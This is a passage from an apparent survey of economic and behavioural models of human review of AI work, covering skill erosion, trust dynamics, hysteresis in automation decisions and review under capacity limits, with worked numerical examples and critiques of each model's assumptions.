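Each person's knowledge, *z*, is the share of problems they can solve alone. "Workers" attempt problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver can therefore support 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) workers with knowledge *z*. If *h* is a half and workers can solve 60% of problems themselves, a solver can support five workers, who together pass on two problems, each taking half the solver's time.

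This is management by exception, which works much like a review boundary. Workers at the bottom of the hierarchy handle routine cases and pass hard ones to better-paid people with scarcer skills.

The AI in the model can do whatever a person with knowledge *z*<sub>AI</sub> can do, and firms can run as many copies as their computing power allows. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so there are more AI agents than people can work with. The outcome depends on whether the AI is "basic", with the knowledge of a pre-AI worker, or "advanced", with the knowledge of a pre-AI solver.

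With *h* = 1/2 and knowledge spread evenly across the population, the model's conditions give the following shares.

| What people do | No AI | Basic AI (solves 42.5% of problems) | Advanced AI (solves 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work, with help | 76.4% | 42.5% | 85% |
| Routine work, alone | 0% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Handle exceptions | 23.6% | 46.7% | 15% |

Basic AI doubles the share of people who handle exceptions. It supplies cheap workers for routine tasks, and those workers need solvers to handle the exceptions, so the most knowledgeable of the former workers become solvers. Advanced AI has the opposite effect. It supplies cheap solvers, so only people who know more than the AI can still make a living from hard problems. If AI passes from basic to advanced, many of the people who became solvers will have to return to routine work.

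#### Who gains and who loses

Ide and Talamàs show that the best solvers go to work with the AI whether it is basic or advanced. With basic AI, this leaves weaker solvers to help other people. In the example, the least knowledgeable worker now gets help from someone who can solve 53% of problems, instead of someone who can solve 76%. If solving one problem earns 1, that worker's income falls from 0.36 to 0.27. With advanced AI, the least knowledgeable third of people get help from the AI, which solves 85% of problems, and the least knowledgeable worker's income rises to about 0.43. The most knowledgeable person's income rises from 1.58 to 2 in both cases.

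They also consider an AI that can only advise, either because the technology is limited or because a rule forbids it to work alone. The least knowledgeable person then earns 0.43 with the basic AI and 0.85 with the advanced one, far more than if the AI could work alone, because it helps such people without competing with them. But the economy produces less, since much of the computing power goes unused, and people near the top earn less than they would with an AI that can work alone. A rule that keeps people in charge of every case therefore benefits some people, who may defend it for reasons unrelated to safety, just as pilots' unions had an interest in protecting jobs as well as passengers.

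Ide and Talamàs think this distinction explains some conflicting evidence. In studies where AI advises staff, such as one at a customer support center, the least skilled tend to gain most. But after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, job postings for entry-level office work fell while those for executives rose, as their model predicts for a basic AI that works alone. The explanation is reasonable, but many other things affect job postings, and they describe their examples of reorganization in law firms and investment banks as anecdotal.

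The same AI may be basic in one country and advanced in another. Where people are more knowledgeable or can communicate more easily, it takes more knowledge to become a solver, so an AI that moves people up to harder problems in a rich country might move them down in a poorer one. In their 2024 version, Ide and Talamàs add that basic AI leads to smaller, less productive firms, and advanced AI to larger, more productive ones.

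#### What the model holds fixed

In the model, the knowledge of each person and of the AI is fixed, and people change jobs instantly and at no cost. There is always more work than people and AI agents can do together; otherwise, everyone who knows less than the AI would be unemployed. The AI's knowledge is also always incomplete. If it were complete (*z*<sub>AI</sub> = 1), the results would change abruptly, and the most knowledgeable people would lose too.

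The most important assumption for review is that workers and AI agents know when they are stuck. In the model, an agent that can't solve a problem asks for help and never hands in a wrong answer, so solvers see all the cases that need them and only those. Real agents make mistakes without noticing, and finding those mistakes takes time that the model doesn't include.

Even with this generous assumption, the formula for a solver's team shows how a change in context can exhaust review capacity. With *h* = 1/2, one solver can support about 13 agents that each solve 85% of their problems. If a sudden change lowers that to 70%, the agents send the solver four problems instead of two, and the solver has time for only half of them. The overload is greater with better agents, because one solver supports more of them. One solver can support 40 agents that each solve 95% of their problems, but if the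 same 15-point fall takes them to 80%, they send up eight problems, four times what the solver can handle. In the model, enough people would immediately become solvers to handle the rest, but a real organization would first have to find them.

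## How trust and lost practice move the boundary, 1992–2026

People find out how good a machine is mainly by using it, and they get worse at tasks they stop doing. As a result, someone who distrusts a machine may never learn that it has improved, and someone who relies on one for years may get so bad at reviewing its work that their checks are no longer worth doing. Most of the economic models from 2016 to 2025 leave out both effects, because they keep people's skills fixed and assume that everyone knows how good the machine is.

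### Trust builds slowly and falls quickly

In 1992 Lee and Moray published an experiment in which volunteers ran a simulated pasteurization plant. The volunteers could control each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it on automatic, and they rated their trust after each of 60 trials. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply on trials 26 and 40, when a pump failed.

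Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model in which trust depended on its level in the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. They suggested that operators choose between manual and automatic control by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. In a 1994 follow-up experiment, they found that people generally used the automation when their trust was higher than their self-confidence and took manual control when it was lower.

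Yang and colleagues had 75 people try to recognize pictures with help from a computer that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The computer's failures again changed trust more than its successes did. Trust also rose more after a success if the person had first given the wrong answer, so people seem to have judged the computer partly by whether it improved on their own answers.

A person can react more strongly to a machine's failures than to its successes without being biased. Suppose trust is a person's estimate of how often the machine is right, and each success moves it a tenth of the way toward 100% while each failure moves it a tenth of the way toward 0%. When trust is at 90%, a success raises it by one percentage point and a failure lowers it by nine.

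Suppose this person is 70% sure of their own answers and uses the machine only while their trust in it is above 70%. Three failures in a row lower their trust from 90% to about 66%, and they switch to manual control. They no longer see the machine's results, so their trust stays there even if somebody repairs the machine the next day.

Gao and Lee built a fuller model of this loop in 2006, in which operators repeatedly choose between manual and automatic control and switch only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. What they learn depends on their earlier choices, so small initial differences can grow until one person relies on the machine almost all the time and another almost never, and both are slow to respond when the machine changes.

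High trust can also be self-sustaining. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that the more operators trusted automation, the less they monitored it. A reviewer who stops reading closely will see fewer of the errors that would have lowered their trust.

### A simple model of practice and review

Sensible self-confidence depends on actual skill, which needs practice. *Skill erosion* happens when a person loses the ability to do or check a task because of too little practice. A small change to the earlier worked example shows how skill erosion can create a tipping point.

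As before, an error costs $1,000, a review costs $50, and *a* is the machine's error rate on the hardest cases. If reviewers catch a fraction *q* of errors, an organization that considers only current costs will have them review this share of cases:

*r* = 1 − 0.05/(*q*·*a*), or zero if that is negative

Now let *q* depend on practice. Suppose that people who review nothing end up catching 20% of errors, that people who review everything end up catching all of them, and that skill moves gradually toward a level between the two:

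d*q*/d*t* = λ(0.2 + 0.8*r* − *q*)

Here λ is the speed at which people learn and forget. Skill stops changing when *q* = 0.2 + 0.8*r*. Substituting the formula for *r* gives *q*² − *q* + 0.04/*a* = 0, which has two solutions:

*q* = (1 ± √(1 − 0.16/*a*))/2

The larger solution is a stable equilibrium. The smaller one, if it is above 20%, is a tipping point. Reviewers who start above it get enough work to improve, while those who start below it get less and less work until they review nothing.

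| Error rate on the hardest cases (*a*) | Errors that practiced reviewers catch | Share they review | Tipping point in skill | Cost per case with practiced reviewers | Cost per case with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 91% | 89% | none | $69 | $250 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 75% | 20% | $69 | $125 |
| 0.20 | 72% | 65% | 28% | $69 | $100 |
| 0.18 | 67% | 58% | 33% | $70 | $90 |
| 0.16 | 50% | 38% | 50% | $74 | $80 |
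| 0.15 | no equilibrium | none | none | none | $75 |

Between 0.16 and 0.25, the same machine and cases allow two stable equilibria, one with practiced reviewers and one with no review. When the machine improves past 0.16, the equilibrium with reviewers disappears. The reviewers' skill then falls to 20%, and the share of cases they review drops from 38% to zero.

If a context change later raises *a* to 0.2, the reviews don't resume, because a review costs $50 and an unpracticed reviewer would save only $40 even on the hardest case. The organization pays $100 per case, although it would pay $69 if its reviewers had kept their skill. Review becomes worthwhile again only when *a* is above 0.25. This hysteresis can occur even if nobody disbands the review team.

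As *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the machine makes 60% fewer errors, but the cost per case stays at about $69 because the reviewers' lost skill cancels out nearly all of the improvement.

These results depend on how much skill survives without practice. If unpracticed reviewers still caught half of the errors, the share they review would shrink smoothly to zero, with no tipping point. The results also assume that the organization is short-sighted. At *a* = 0.2, it could recover by requiring people to review the hardest 10% of cases, whatever their skill. That would raise their skill to 28%, just past the tipping point, and further reviews would then be worthwhile.

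Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, examine why a rational firm might still let its workers lose skill. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the trap arises when the person who decides how much AI to use has a shorter horizon than the worker, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker. *The Capability Transfer* extends the argument to managers, who see the savings in wages, while the loss of people who could adapt to something new appears in no account.

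Abrupt changes can also occur without loss of skill. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove that a worker weighing success against effort will usually delegate a task entirely or not at all. A tiny difference in checking ability can therefore determine whether a worker checks the AI's output or passes it on unchecked. In their model, a worker's choice does not depend on past behavior, so a worker who regains the ability to check starts checking again.

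### When people copy their colleagues

Reliance can spread through a whole profession. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which people work alone or with AI and tend to copy others who do better. The payoff for working alone equals the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. The payoff for working with AI is a benefit *b* minus a penalty that grows as more people adopt AI and their output becomes more alike, reaching *c* when everyone uses it. Skill rises toward 1 with practice and falls toward 0 with reliance on AI.

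In a simplified version, two stable states are possible only if 1 − *c* is greater than 8*m*, where *m* is the rate at which people switch at random. With *c* = 0.25 and *m* = 0.002, people adopt AI en masse when *b* reaches about 0.925 but give it up only when *b* falls to about 0.325. The simplification exaggerates this trap because it treats everyone as having the average skill. If people rarely switch, those who work without AI keep their skill, and the trap is weaker. But the population may then split into experts and people who can't work without AI.

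Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, examines when people who rely on AI will return to working without it. Someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, and others will copy them only if they relearn the work before returning to AI. Without the crowding penalty, experts adopt AI when *b* is above 1. With one set of learning speeds, a population that relies on AI stops using it only when *b* falls below 0.32. This lower threshold depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they forget. A period of low prices could therefore leave a profession dependent on AI even after prices rise again, though faster retraining would make that less likely.

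These models are about people who use AI for their own work, not reviewers. They apply to review to the extent that doing a task teaches people to check it.

### Is human review of AI unstable?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a much broader claim, that the arrangement in which people supervise AI is "dynamically unstable". In their core model, human experience *S* grows with the time people spend on routine work (*T*<sub>m</sub>) and simulated practice (*T*<sub>sim</sub>), and fades at rate *d*:

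d*S*/d*t* = *T*<sub>m</sub> + *T*<sub>sim</sub> − *dS*

Experience, *S*, settles at (*T*<sub>m</sub> + *T*<sub>sim</sub>)/*d*, where *T*<sub>m</sub> is the share of time people spend on routine work, *T*<sub>sim</sub> is the share they spend on simulated practice, and *d* is the fraction of their experience they lose each year. Checking a task costs the wage times the delay before its outcome is known, divided by *S*. If people spend 40% of their time on routine work, do no simulated practice and lose 10% of their experience a year, *S* settles at 4. If AI reduces routine work to 10% of their time, *S* falls to 1 and every check costs four times as much. Some checks will then exceed the budget, and those tasks will go unchecked. People could prevent this by spending 30% of their time on simulated practice.

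Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop", because juniors used to gain experience from the routine work. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who correct an AI produce the training data for the system that replaces them.

A second equation covers alignment, τ, which measures from 0 to 1 how well AI systems do what people intend:

dτ/d*t* = (1 − τ)*T*<sub>nm</sub> − τηΔ*m*

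Alignment settles at *T*<sub>nm</sub>/(*T*<sub>nm</sub> + ηΔ*m*), where *T*<sub>nm</sub> is the share of their time people spend steering and checking AI. Δ*m* is the gap between the share of tasks AI can do cheaply and the share people can afford to check, or zero if people can afford to check more than AI can do cheaply. η is how strongly this gap causes drift. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.4, spending 10% of human time on oversight keeps alignment at 0.2, and spending 50% keeps it at 0.56. If there is a gap and no oversight, alignment decays toward zero.

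Catalini and colleagues prove that for any fixed division of time, experience has exactly one equilibrium and always returns to it. Their equations therefore don't justify the word "unstable" as economists and mathematicians normally use it. The equilibrium falls as AI takes over routine work, but experience would recover if that work came back.

The core model has no tipping point because it has no feedback loop. Firms automate a task whenever AI is cheaper than the wage, whether or not anyone can check the result, so weaker reviewers don't lead to more automation. Catalini and colleagues describe two futures, a "Hollow Economy" and an "Augmented Economy", but only sketch how an economy would end up in one or the other. The alignment equation is also an assumption. Catalini and colleagues say that better design of AI systems can lower η, which would raise alignment without more hours of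 human oversight. But they don't estimate η, so the equation can't show how much oversight is enough.

### Whom juniors learn from

Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, finds that automation could damage expertise even if firms keep hiring as many juniors. In Ide's model, each junior works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill. If the best expert used to train four juniors but now needs only two because machines do some of the juniors' tasks, two less skilled experts hire the other two. Output rises and nobody loses a job, but only half as many juniors learn from the best expert.

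Juniors would pay to keep those places, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill, so the most they can offer is to work for nothing. The best expert therefore has too little reason to keep them. But if automation lets top experts run more projects at once, they may train more juniors, which would speed up growth.

Early studies find weaker employment for juniors in occupations exposed to AI, but Ide notes that they don't track where those juniors go instead. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) warns that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI and will eventually retire. So organizations may not notice a shortage of good reviewers for years.

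### The threshold near 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put a number on the danger. Their model follows human skill *H* and the share of tasks people delegate, *D*:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

People learn from the tasks they still do and forget as they delegate. They learn very slowly if they have almost no skill left (ε is 0.01). They delegate more when the AI's capability *K* exceeds their own skill and when other people delegate. The "paradox" is that a better AI can leave people worse off, much as extra food can destabilize populations of predators and prey.

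The state of full skill and no delegation is stable for every *K* below 1, and the state of no skill and full delegation is always stable. Both results follow from the equations. The threshold at 0.85 appears only in simulations of 100 people, where random disturbances can push people out of the skilled state well before *K* reaches 1. Average skill was 0.59 at *K* = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and about 0.05 at 0.95. With other parameters, the threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis, not an established fact.

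The model's link to data is weak. The paper fits each profession's rate of forgetting to a single number, so the fit had to be perfect. For pilots, it treats a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill. It also fits the model to 102 average math scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The model explains 95% of the variation with three parameters. But the average score in richer countries fell only from 500 to 472 in two decades, so the data contain no collapse that could reveal a threshold.

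*K* is also hard to measure. Park and colleagues estimate it by dividing an AI's score on four tests by an expert's, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. By that measure, AI passed the threshold years ago in much professional work, but test scores probably overstate how much of a job people can hand over.

### Two more traps

*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring. An AI that supplies finished answers reduces this exploration. With Battu's illustrative numbers, the ability collapses once AI use passes 58% of its maximum, and it may not recover after people stop using AI.

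With the same numbers, an organization that stops using AI stays trapped only if it has less than about 5% of the full ability left. Above that, it recovers by itself. The trap also requires that people with more ability learn disproportionately faster. If they don't, recovery is smooth. An AI that gets people to compare hypotheses instead of giving them an answer raises their ability.

Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, applies similar reasoning to how firms design jobs and describes two stable states. In the "automation trap", workers have little authority to act on or overrule the AI, so they learn little, and their low skill makes it unprofitable to give them more authority. In the other state, workers are skilled enough to make better jobs profitable, and those jobs build their skill. A large investment in education, a subsidy for redesigning jobs, or a legal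 minimum standard for jobs could move a firm out of the trap. The paper also examines data on 6,799 Colombian manufacturers, in which better-managed firms tended to innovate more. The data are from 2019–2020 and don't show whether firms get stuck in the trap.

| Model | Derived from the equations | Simulated, illustrated or sketched |
|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues | When two stable states exist, in the simplified version | How differences in individual skill weaken the trap |
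| Lambiotte | Thresholds for adopting AI and for giving it up | Lasting effects of a temporary advantage |
| Catalini and colleagues | One stable level of experience, which falls with automation | The two future economies |
| Ide | Automation can slow growth by changing whom juniors learn from | Not central to the argument |
| Park and colleagues | Two stable states when *K* is below 1 | The threshold near 0.85 and the benefits of practice |
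| Battu | A tipping point and hysteresis, if skill speeds up learning enough | The 58% threshold |
| Espinal Maya | Two stable states, if skill and job design reinforce each other enough | Not central to the argument |

The proofs show what follows from the assumptions. None of the tipping points comes from watching people pass one.

### Colonoscopists after three months with AI

The closest evidence on reviewers comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

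A rough 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study was observational, so it can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, patients or other conditions, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out. The centers also did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382 in total, counting those with AI), so the endoscopists may have been more rushed.

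Three months also seems a short time for people who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the computer to point things out, a habit that could fade within weeks of working without it. The study is some evidence that relying on AI makes reviewers worse when they work unaided, but it did not test whether detection recovered, so it is no evidence that the decline lasts. A trial that gave AI to randomly chosen endoscopists, took it away again and kept testing them could show whether AI causes the decline and whether it lasts.

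Studies of learning suggest that whether AI help harms learning depends on the kind of help. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on a later exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did no worse. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports a similar pattern among programmers, who lost understanding if they delegated everything but could still learn if they used AI in other ways. In both cases, the people who were harmed failed to acquire a skill, which is closer to the problem of juniors than to that of experienced reviewers.

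Some tools don't harm skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. It concludes that whether generative AI breaks this pattern is an open question.

### Keeping the skill or doing without it

The simplest remedy is to make people practice. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they can resume. In Park and colleagues' simulations at *K* = 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises their average skill by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. Requiring 40% raises it to just over 0.5. Letting the AI fail a quarter of the time also helps, because people then have to do the work themselves.

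People can also practice on simulated cases. Gan and Gan cite evidence that doctors learn some specific skills better from well-designed simulation than from ordinary clinical training. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because a machine can learn any task that can be simulated perfectly. Simulated practice would then be least useful for the unfamiliar cases where people need to catch the machine's errors. But an imperfect simulator can still keep a reviewer alert, and pilots can use a flight simulator to rehearse an engine failure that most of them will never experience.

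Better checking tools can catch more errors while they work but leave an organization less able to catch errors when they fail. Gan and Gan model an organization whose people and automated checker look for errors together. While the checker works, improving it makes each unit of human skill less valuable, so the organization invests less in skill. In their example, replacing the weakest checker with the best one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3%. But the organization then stops routine practice, and when the checker fails, the organization catches only 21.5% of errors instead of 75.0%.

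This is a choice. In the example, the organization starts retraining at once and narrows the gap to 6 percentage points within ten periods. In the meantime, it could raise detection from 21.5% to 50.6% by flagging more cases as suspicious, which would increase false alarms from 5% to 20% of good cases. Keeping its people skilled enough to catch at least half of all errors during any failure, without extra false alarms, would add about 15% to its costs. It would have to start early, though. If 10% of skill fades each period and new training takes four periods to help, it needs 37% more skill at the start than at the end.

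A skill may also become obsolete. Park and colleagues find that people who can reallocate their time can end up slightly better off overall if they lose one skill while improving another, as long as AI can't do both. In the simple model of practice and review, once *a* is below about 0.14, the organization pays less without reviewers than it ever paid with them.

Whether to keep the reviewers depends on how often conditions get worse. Suppose *a* is normally 0.1 but sometimes rises to 0.2. Having people review 65% of cases at all times, enough to keep their skill at 72%, costs less than an extra $1 per case in normal conditions and saves $31 per case in bad ones. This saves money overall if conditions are bad more than about 3% of the time. If *a* is normally 0.02, the same amount of review costs an extra $26 per case in normal conditions, and conditions would have to be bad almost half the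 time to justify it.

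## Growing capability, sudden change and scarce reviewers: models of 2026

Even well-practiced reviewers can make a good machine's decisions worse, and an organization can have far too few of them after a sudden change. Papers from 2026 model how an AI's steady improvement changes who should decide, how a sudden drop in its reliability overloads reviewers, and why accountability shifts later than the work does.

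### When an AI's help does harm

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease. A doctor flags 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and an AI does equally well. A patient flagged by the doctor has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the AI also flags the patient, and its errors are unrelated to the doctor's, the chance rises to 83.1%.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use this example to show how informative two independent sources can be together. But if the doctor and the AI both judge from the same X-ray and make the same errors, the AI's flag adds nothing, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as separate confirmation, a mistake called correlation neglect, will believe it is 83.1%.

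In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from their own clues and the AI's estimate, and the loss is the square of the final error. All the clues are equally informative. The person knows how good the AI is but doesn't allow for the clues they share. Let *p* be the value of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the value of the person's clues and *m* the value of the AI's. (Technically, each is a precision, the inverse of a variance.) The overlap, *v*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The expected losses are:

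- 1/(*p* + *h*) if the person decides alone
- 1/(*p* + *m*) if the AI decides alone
- 1/*T* + 2*vm*/*T*² if the person decides with the AI's help, where *T* = *p* + *h* + *m*

The term 2*vm*/*T*² is the cost of overlap. It covers both the new information the AI fails to bring and the person's double counting.

Comparing the losses gives two thresholds. The AI helps the person if *m* is above (*p* + *h*)(2*v* − 1). When the overlap is less than a half, this number is negative, so even a weak AI helps, because it brings more new clues than old ones. The AI does better alone than the person does with its help once *m* is above

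(*h* − 2*vp* + √((*h* − 2*vp*)² + 8*vh*(*p* + *h*)))/(4*v*)

If *p* and *h* are both 1, the thresholds are:

| Overlap | AI starts to help when its clues are worth | AI does best alone when its clues are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Any amount | 2.56 times the person's |
| 45% | Any amount | 1.55 times the person's |
| 60% | 0.40 times the person's | 1.21 times the person's |
| 85% | Never helps | As much as the person's |

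With more overlap, the AI takes longer to become useful as an assistant but becomes the better decision-maker sooner. In this example, when the overlap is above 75%, working together is never the best option, so the AI should take over as soon as it knows more than the person.

#### Is full automation unavoidable?

Suppose the overlap is 60% and the AI's clues are worth 1.5. The person and the AI share clues worth 0.9, so their combined clues are worth only 1.6, but the person counts the shared clues twice and treats the total as 2.5. The expected loss is 0.500 for the person alone, 0.433 for the person with the AI and 0.400 for the AI alone. If the person allowed correctly for the overlap, the loss with the AI's help would fall to 0.397, so the AI does better alone only because of the double counting.

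Amin and colleagues prove that a person who combined the evidence perfectly would always add some value. They conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, automation is "ultimately unavoidable". This doesn't quite follow, even in their model, because the AI may run out of new clues before it can do better alone than with a person. They assume that an improving AI draws more clues from a fixed pool, which keeps the overlap roughly constant. At an overlap of 45%, the AI has to reach 1.55 to do better alone. If everything it can access is worth only 1.4, and the person has other clues that no database records, the two will always do better together.

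The harm from a weak AI is also small in this example. It raises the person's expected loss by less than 1% when the overlap is 60%, and by at most about 7% when the overlap is 85%. The point at which the person should drop out matters more for the review boundary.

Amin and colleagues leave the measurement of overlap to future work, so nobody can yet say where real professions fall in the table. They cite an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing interfaces that help people avoid double counting, either of which would keep people useful for longer.

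### Why gradual cost reductions can cause sudden changes

At the point where the AI starts to do better alone, a tiny improvement changes who should decide every case of that kind. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, find the same kind of jump in a model of costs. In their model, an organization gives a task to a person or an AI, whichever has the lower cost after adding an allowance for risk. The AI's allowance covers unreliability, legal exposure and damage to the organization's reputation.

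If the AI does a share *x* of the work at a cost of *A* per case, and people do the rest at a cost of *H* per case, the average cost is *xA* + (1 − *x*)*H*. This is a straight line in *x*, so the cheapest choice is always *x* = 0 or *x* = 1, and it jumps from 0 to 1 when *A* falls below *H*. Suppose people cost $100 per case and the AI costs $110, and the AI gets $1 cheaper every month. For the first ten months, the organization would save nothing by using the AI, but after that it would save the most by giving the AI all the work.

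Banerjee and Singh point out that the result depends on costs being linear. Suppose some cases are harder for the AI than others, so that its cost rises steadily from *A* on the easiest case to *A* + $40 on the hardest. As *A* falls from $100 to $60, the AI's share of the work rises smoothly from none to all. The review boundary in the first worked example also moved gradually because cases differed in difficulty.

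An organization with many different tasks should therefore see many small jumps at different times, which could look gradual from outside. But if many tasks depend on the same AI model, a new version can make the AI cheaper than people at several of them on the same day.

Banerjee and Singh also derive what they call the "irreversibility of automation": once the AI is cheaper than a person, the work never goes back to that person. But they assume that the AI's cost never rises, that human costs and outside constraints stay the same, and that switching costs nothing, so the person can never become cheaper again. If a context change raised the AI's cost above $100, the work would go straight back to people under their rule.

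### How switching costs create hysteresis

Real organizations have to pay to switch work between people and AI. Moving work to an AI means connecting the AI to existing systems and paying severance to staff, while moving it back means hiring and training people. An organization should switch only if it expects to save more than the switch costs.

Let *n* be the number of cases over which the organization expects the new conditions to last. If it costs *K*<sub>1</sub> to move the work to the AI and *K*<sub>2</sub> to move it back, the organization should:

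- move the work to the AI if *A* is below *H* − *K*<sub>1</sub>/*n*
- move it back to people if *A* is above *H* + *K*<sub>2</sub>/*n*

Suppose *H* is $100, *n* is 20,000, moving to the AI costs $200,000 and moving back costs $600,000. The thresholds are then $90 and $130.

| AI's cost per case | If people do the work now | If the AI does the work now |
|---|---|---|
| Below $90 | Move it to the AI | Leave it |
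| $90 to $130 | Leave it | Leave it |
| Above $130 | Leave it | Move it back to people |

When the AI costs between $90 and $130 per case, both arrangements are stable equilibria, and which one an organization has depends on its history. If the AI's cost falls from $110 to $85, the organization moves the work to the AI. If a context change then raises the cost to $120, the work stays with the AI, even though people did it when the AI cost only $110. Keeping the AI costs $20 more per case than returning the work to people, or $400,000 in all, which is less than the $600,000 cost of switching back.

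The gap between the thresholds is wider when people expect a change to be short. If an organization expects a disruption to last only 5,000 cases, going back to people costs $120 per case, and it should keep using the AI unless the AI's cost rises above $220 per case. An organization may therefore sensibly keep a machine that has become much worse than the people it replaced, if it expects the machine to recover. If the machine doesn't recover, the organization will have paid large extra costs by the time it hires people again.

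Banerjee and Singh include one such cost in an illustrative firm with 256 analysts, though they don't treat it as a switching cost. They count the $500,000 for training the AI as a yearly cost and divide it among all the analysts the AI replaces. Including risk, each analyst costs $101,500 a year, and the AI costs $39,000 for each analyst it replaces, plus a share of the training. Replacing only one analyst would therefore cost $539,000 a year, but replacing all 256 would cost about $41,000 each. The AI is worthwhile only if it replaces more than eight analysts, so a manager would replace everyone if considering the whole department, but no one if considering one job at a time. The firm can't recover the training money once it is spent, which gives it another reason not to reverse the decision.

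### How a queue changes what people should review

An organization that still has reviewers can react to a context change much faster by sending them more cases, but they may already be busy. During the pandemic, many banks' models got worse at the same time, so an overloaded bank could not easily have borrowed reviewers from another.

Wang and Rachev describe the situation at any moment by the number of cases in the review queue (*q*) and the machine's current reliability (its regime, *r*). Cases arrive at random, each with a risk score (*s*). The regime also changes at random. In a bad regime, the machine's errors do more harm on cases with the same scores, and most of the extra harm comes from cases that were already risky.

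Let *L*(*s*, *r*) be the expected loss if the machine decides a case alone, *c* the fee for a review, and *V*(*q*, *r*) the lowest expected cost of everything that happens from now on. A person should review the case if

*L*(*s*, *r*) ≥ *c* + *V*(*q* + 1, *r*) − *V*(*q*, *r*)

The basic review rule has only the fee on the right-hand side. The other two terms give the cost of adding one case to the queue, which Wang and Rachev call the "shadow price" of capacity. They show that this price rises as the queue grows, so busy reviewers should see only the riskier cases.

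A drop in reliability has two opposing effects. The machine's errors become more expensive, which is a reason to review more cases. But if the bad regime is likely to last, many more risky cases are on their way, and a place in the queue becomes more valuable. That is a reason to save reviewers for the worst cases. With the loss formulas from Wang and Rachev's simulation, a review fee of 2 and invented prices for a place in the queue, the review boundary moves like this:

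| Regime | Loss if the machine errs alone | Price of a place in the queue | People review cases with a score above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50*s*² | 0 | 0.20 |
| Normal | 50*s*² | 6 | 0.40 |
| Bad | 100*s*² | 6 | 0.28 |
| Bad | 100*s*² | 14 | 0.40 |
| Bad | 100*s*² | 23 | 0.50 |

If the price stays at 6 when the regime changes, the boundary falls from 0.40 to 0.28 and people review more cases. If the price rises to 14, the boundary stays at 0.40. Above 14, people should review fewer cases than before, even though the machine has become less reliable.

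#### The assumption that makes review expand

Wang and Rachev prove that people should review more cases in a bad regime, but the proof relies on an extra assumption. It assumes that the smallest increase in the machine's expected loss, across all risk scores, is at least as large as the largest increase in the value of a place in the queue, across all queue lengths.

Most of the model's assumptions are about inputs, such as how losses depend on risk scores, and an organization could check them against its records. But one assumption is about the value of a place in the queue, which is part of the solution because it depends on how the organization will handle every future case. Checking that assumption requires solving the problem first, and the solution would already show whether review expands.

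The assumption is also very strict. In the simulation, the machine's loss doubles from 50*s*² to 100*s*², but a case with a risk score of zero has no expected loss in either regime, so the smallest increase across cases is zero. The assumption then holds only if the price of a place in the queue never rises in a bad regime. It therefore excludes the price rise that could make people review less.

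The proof needs only a weaker condition, that at each queue length the extra loss on a case at the old boundary is at least as large as the rise in the price. In the table, that extra loss is 8 (from 8 to 16), so the price can rise by up to 8, from 6 to 14. This condition still depends on the solution, but it is much more plausible when errors cause large losses and bad regimes are short. In the simulation, the boundary did fall in the bad regime. More review is usually the right response to a less reliable machine, but not when reviewers are scarce and the machine will stay unreliable for a long time.

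#### What the simulation found

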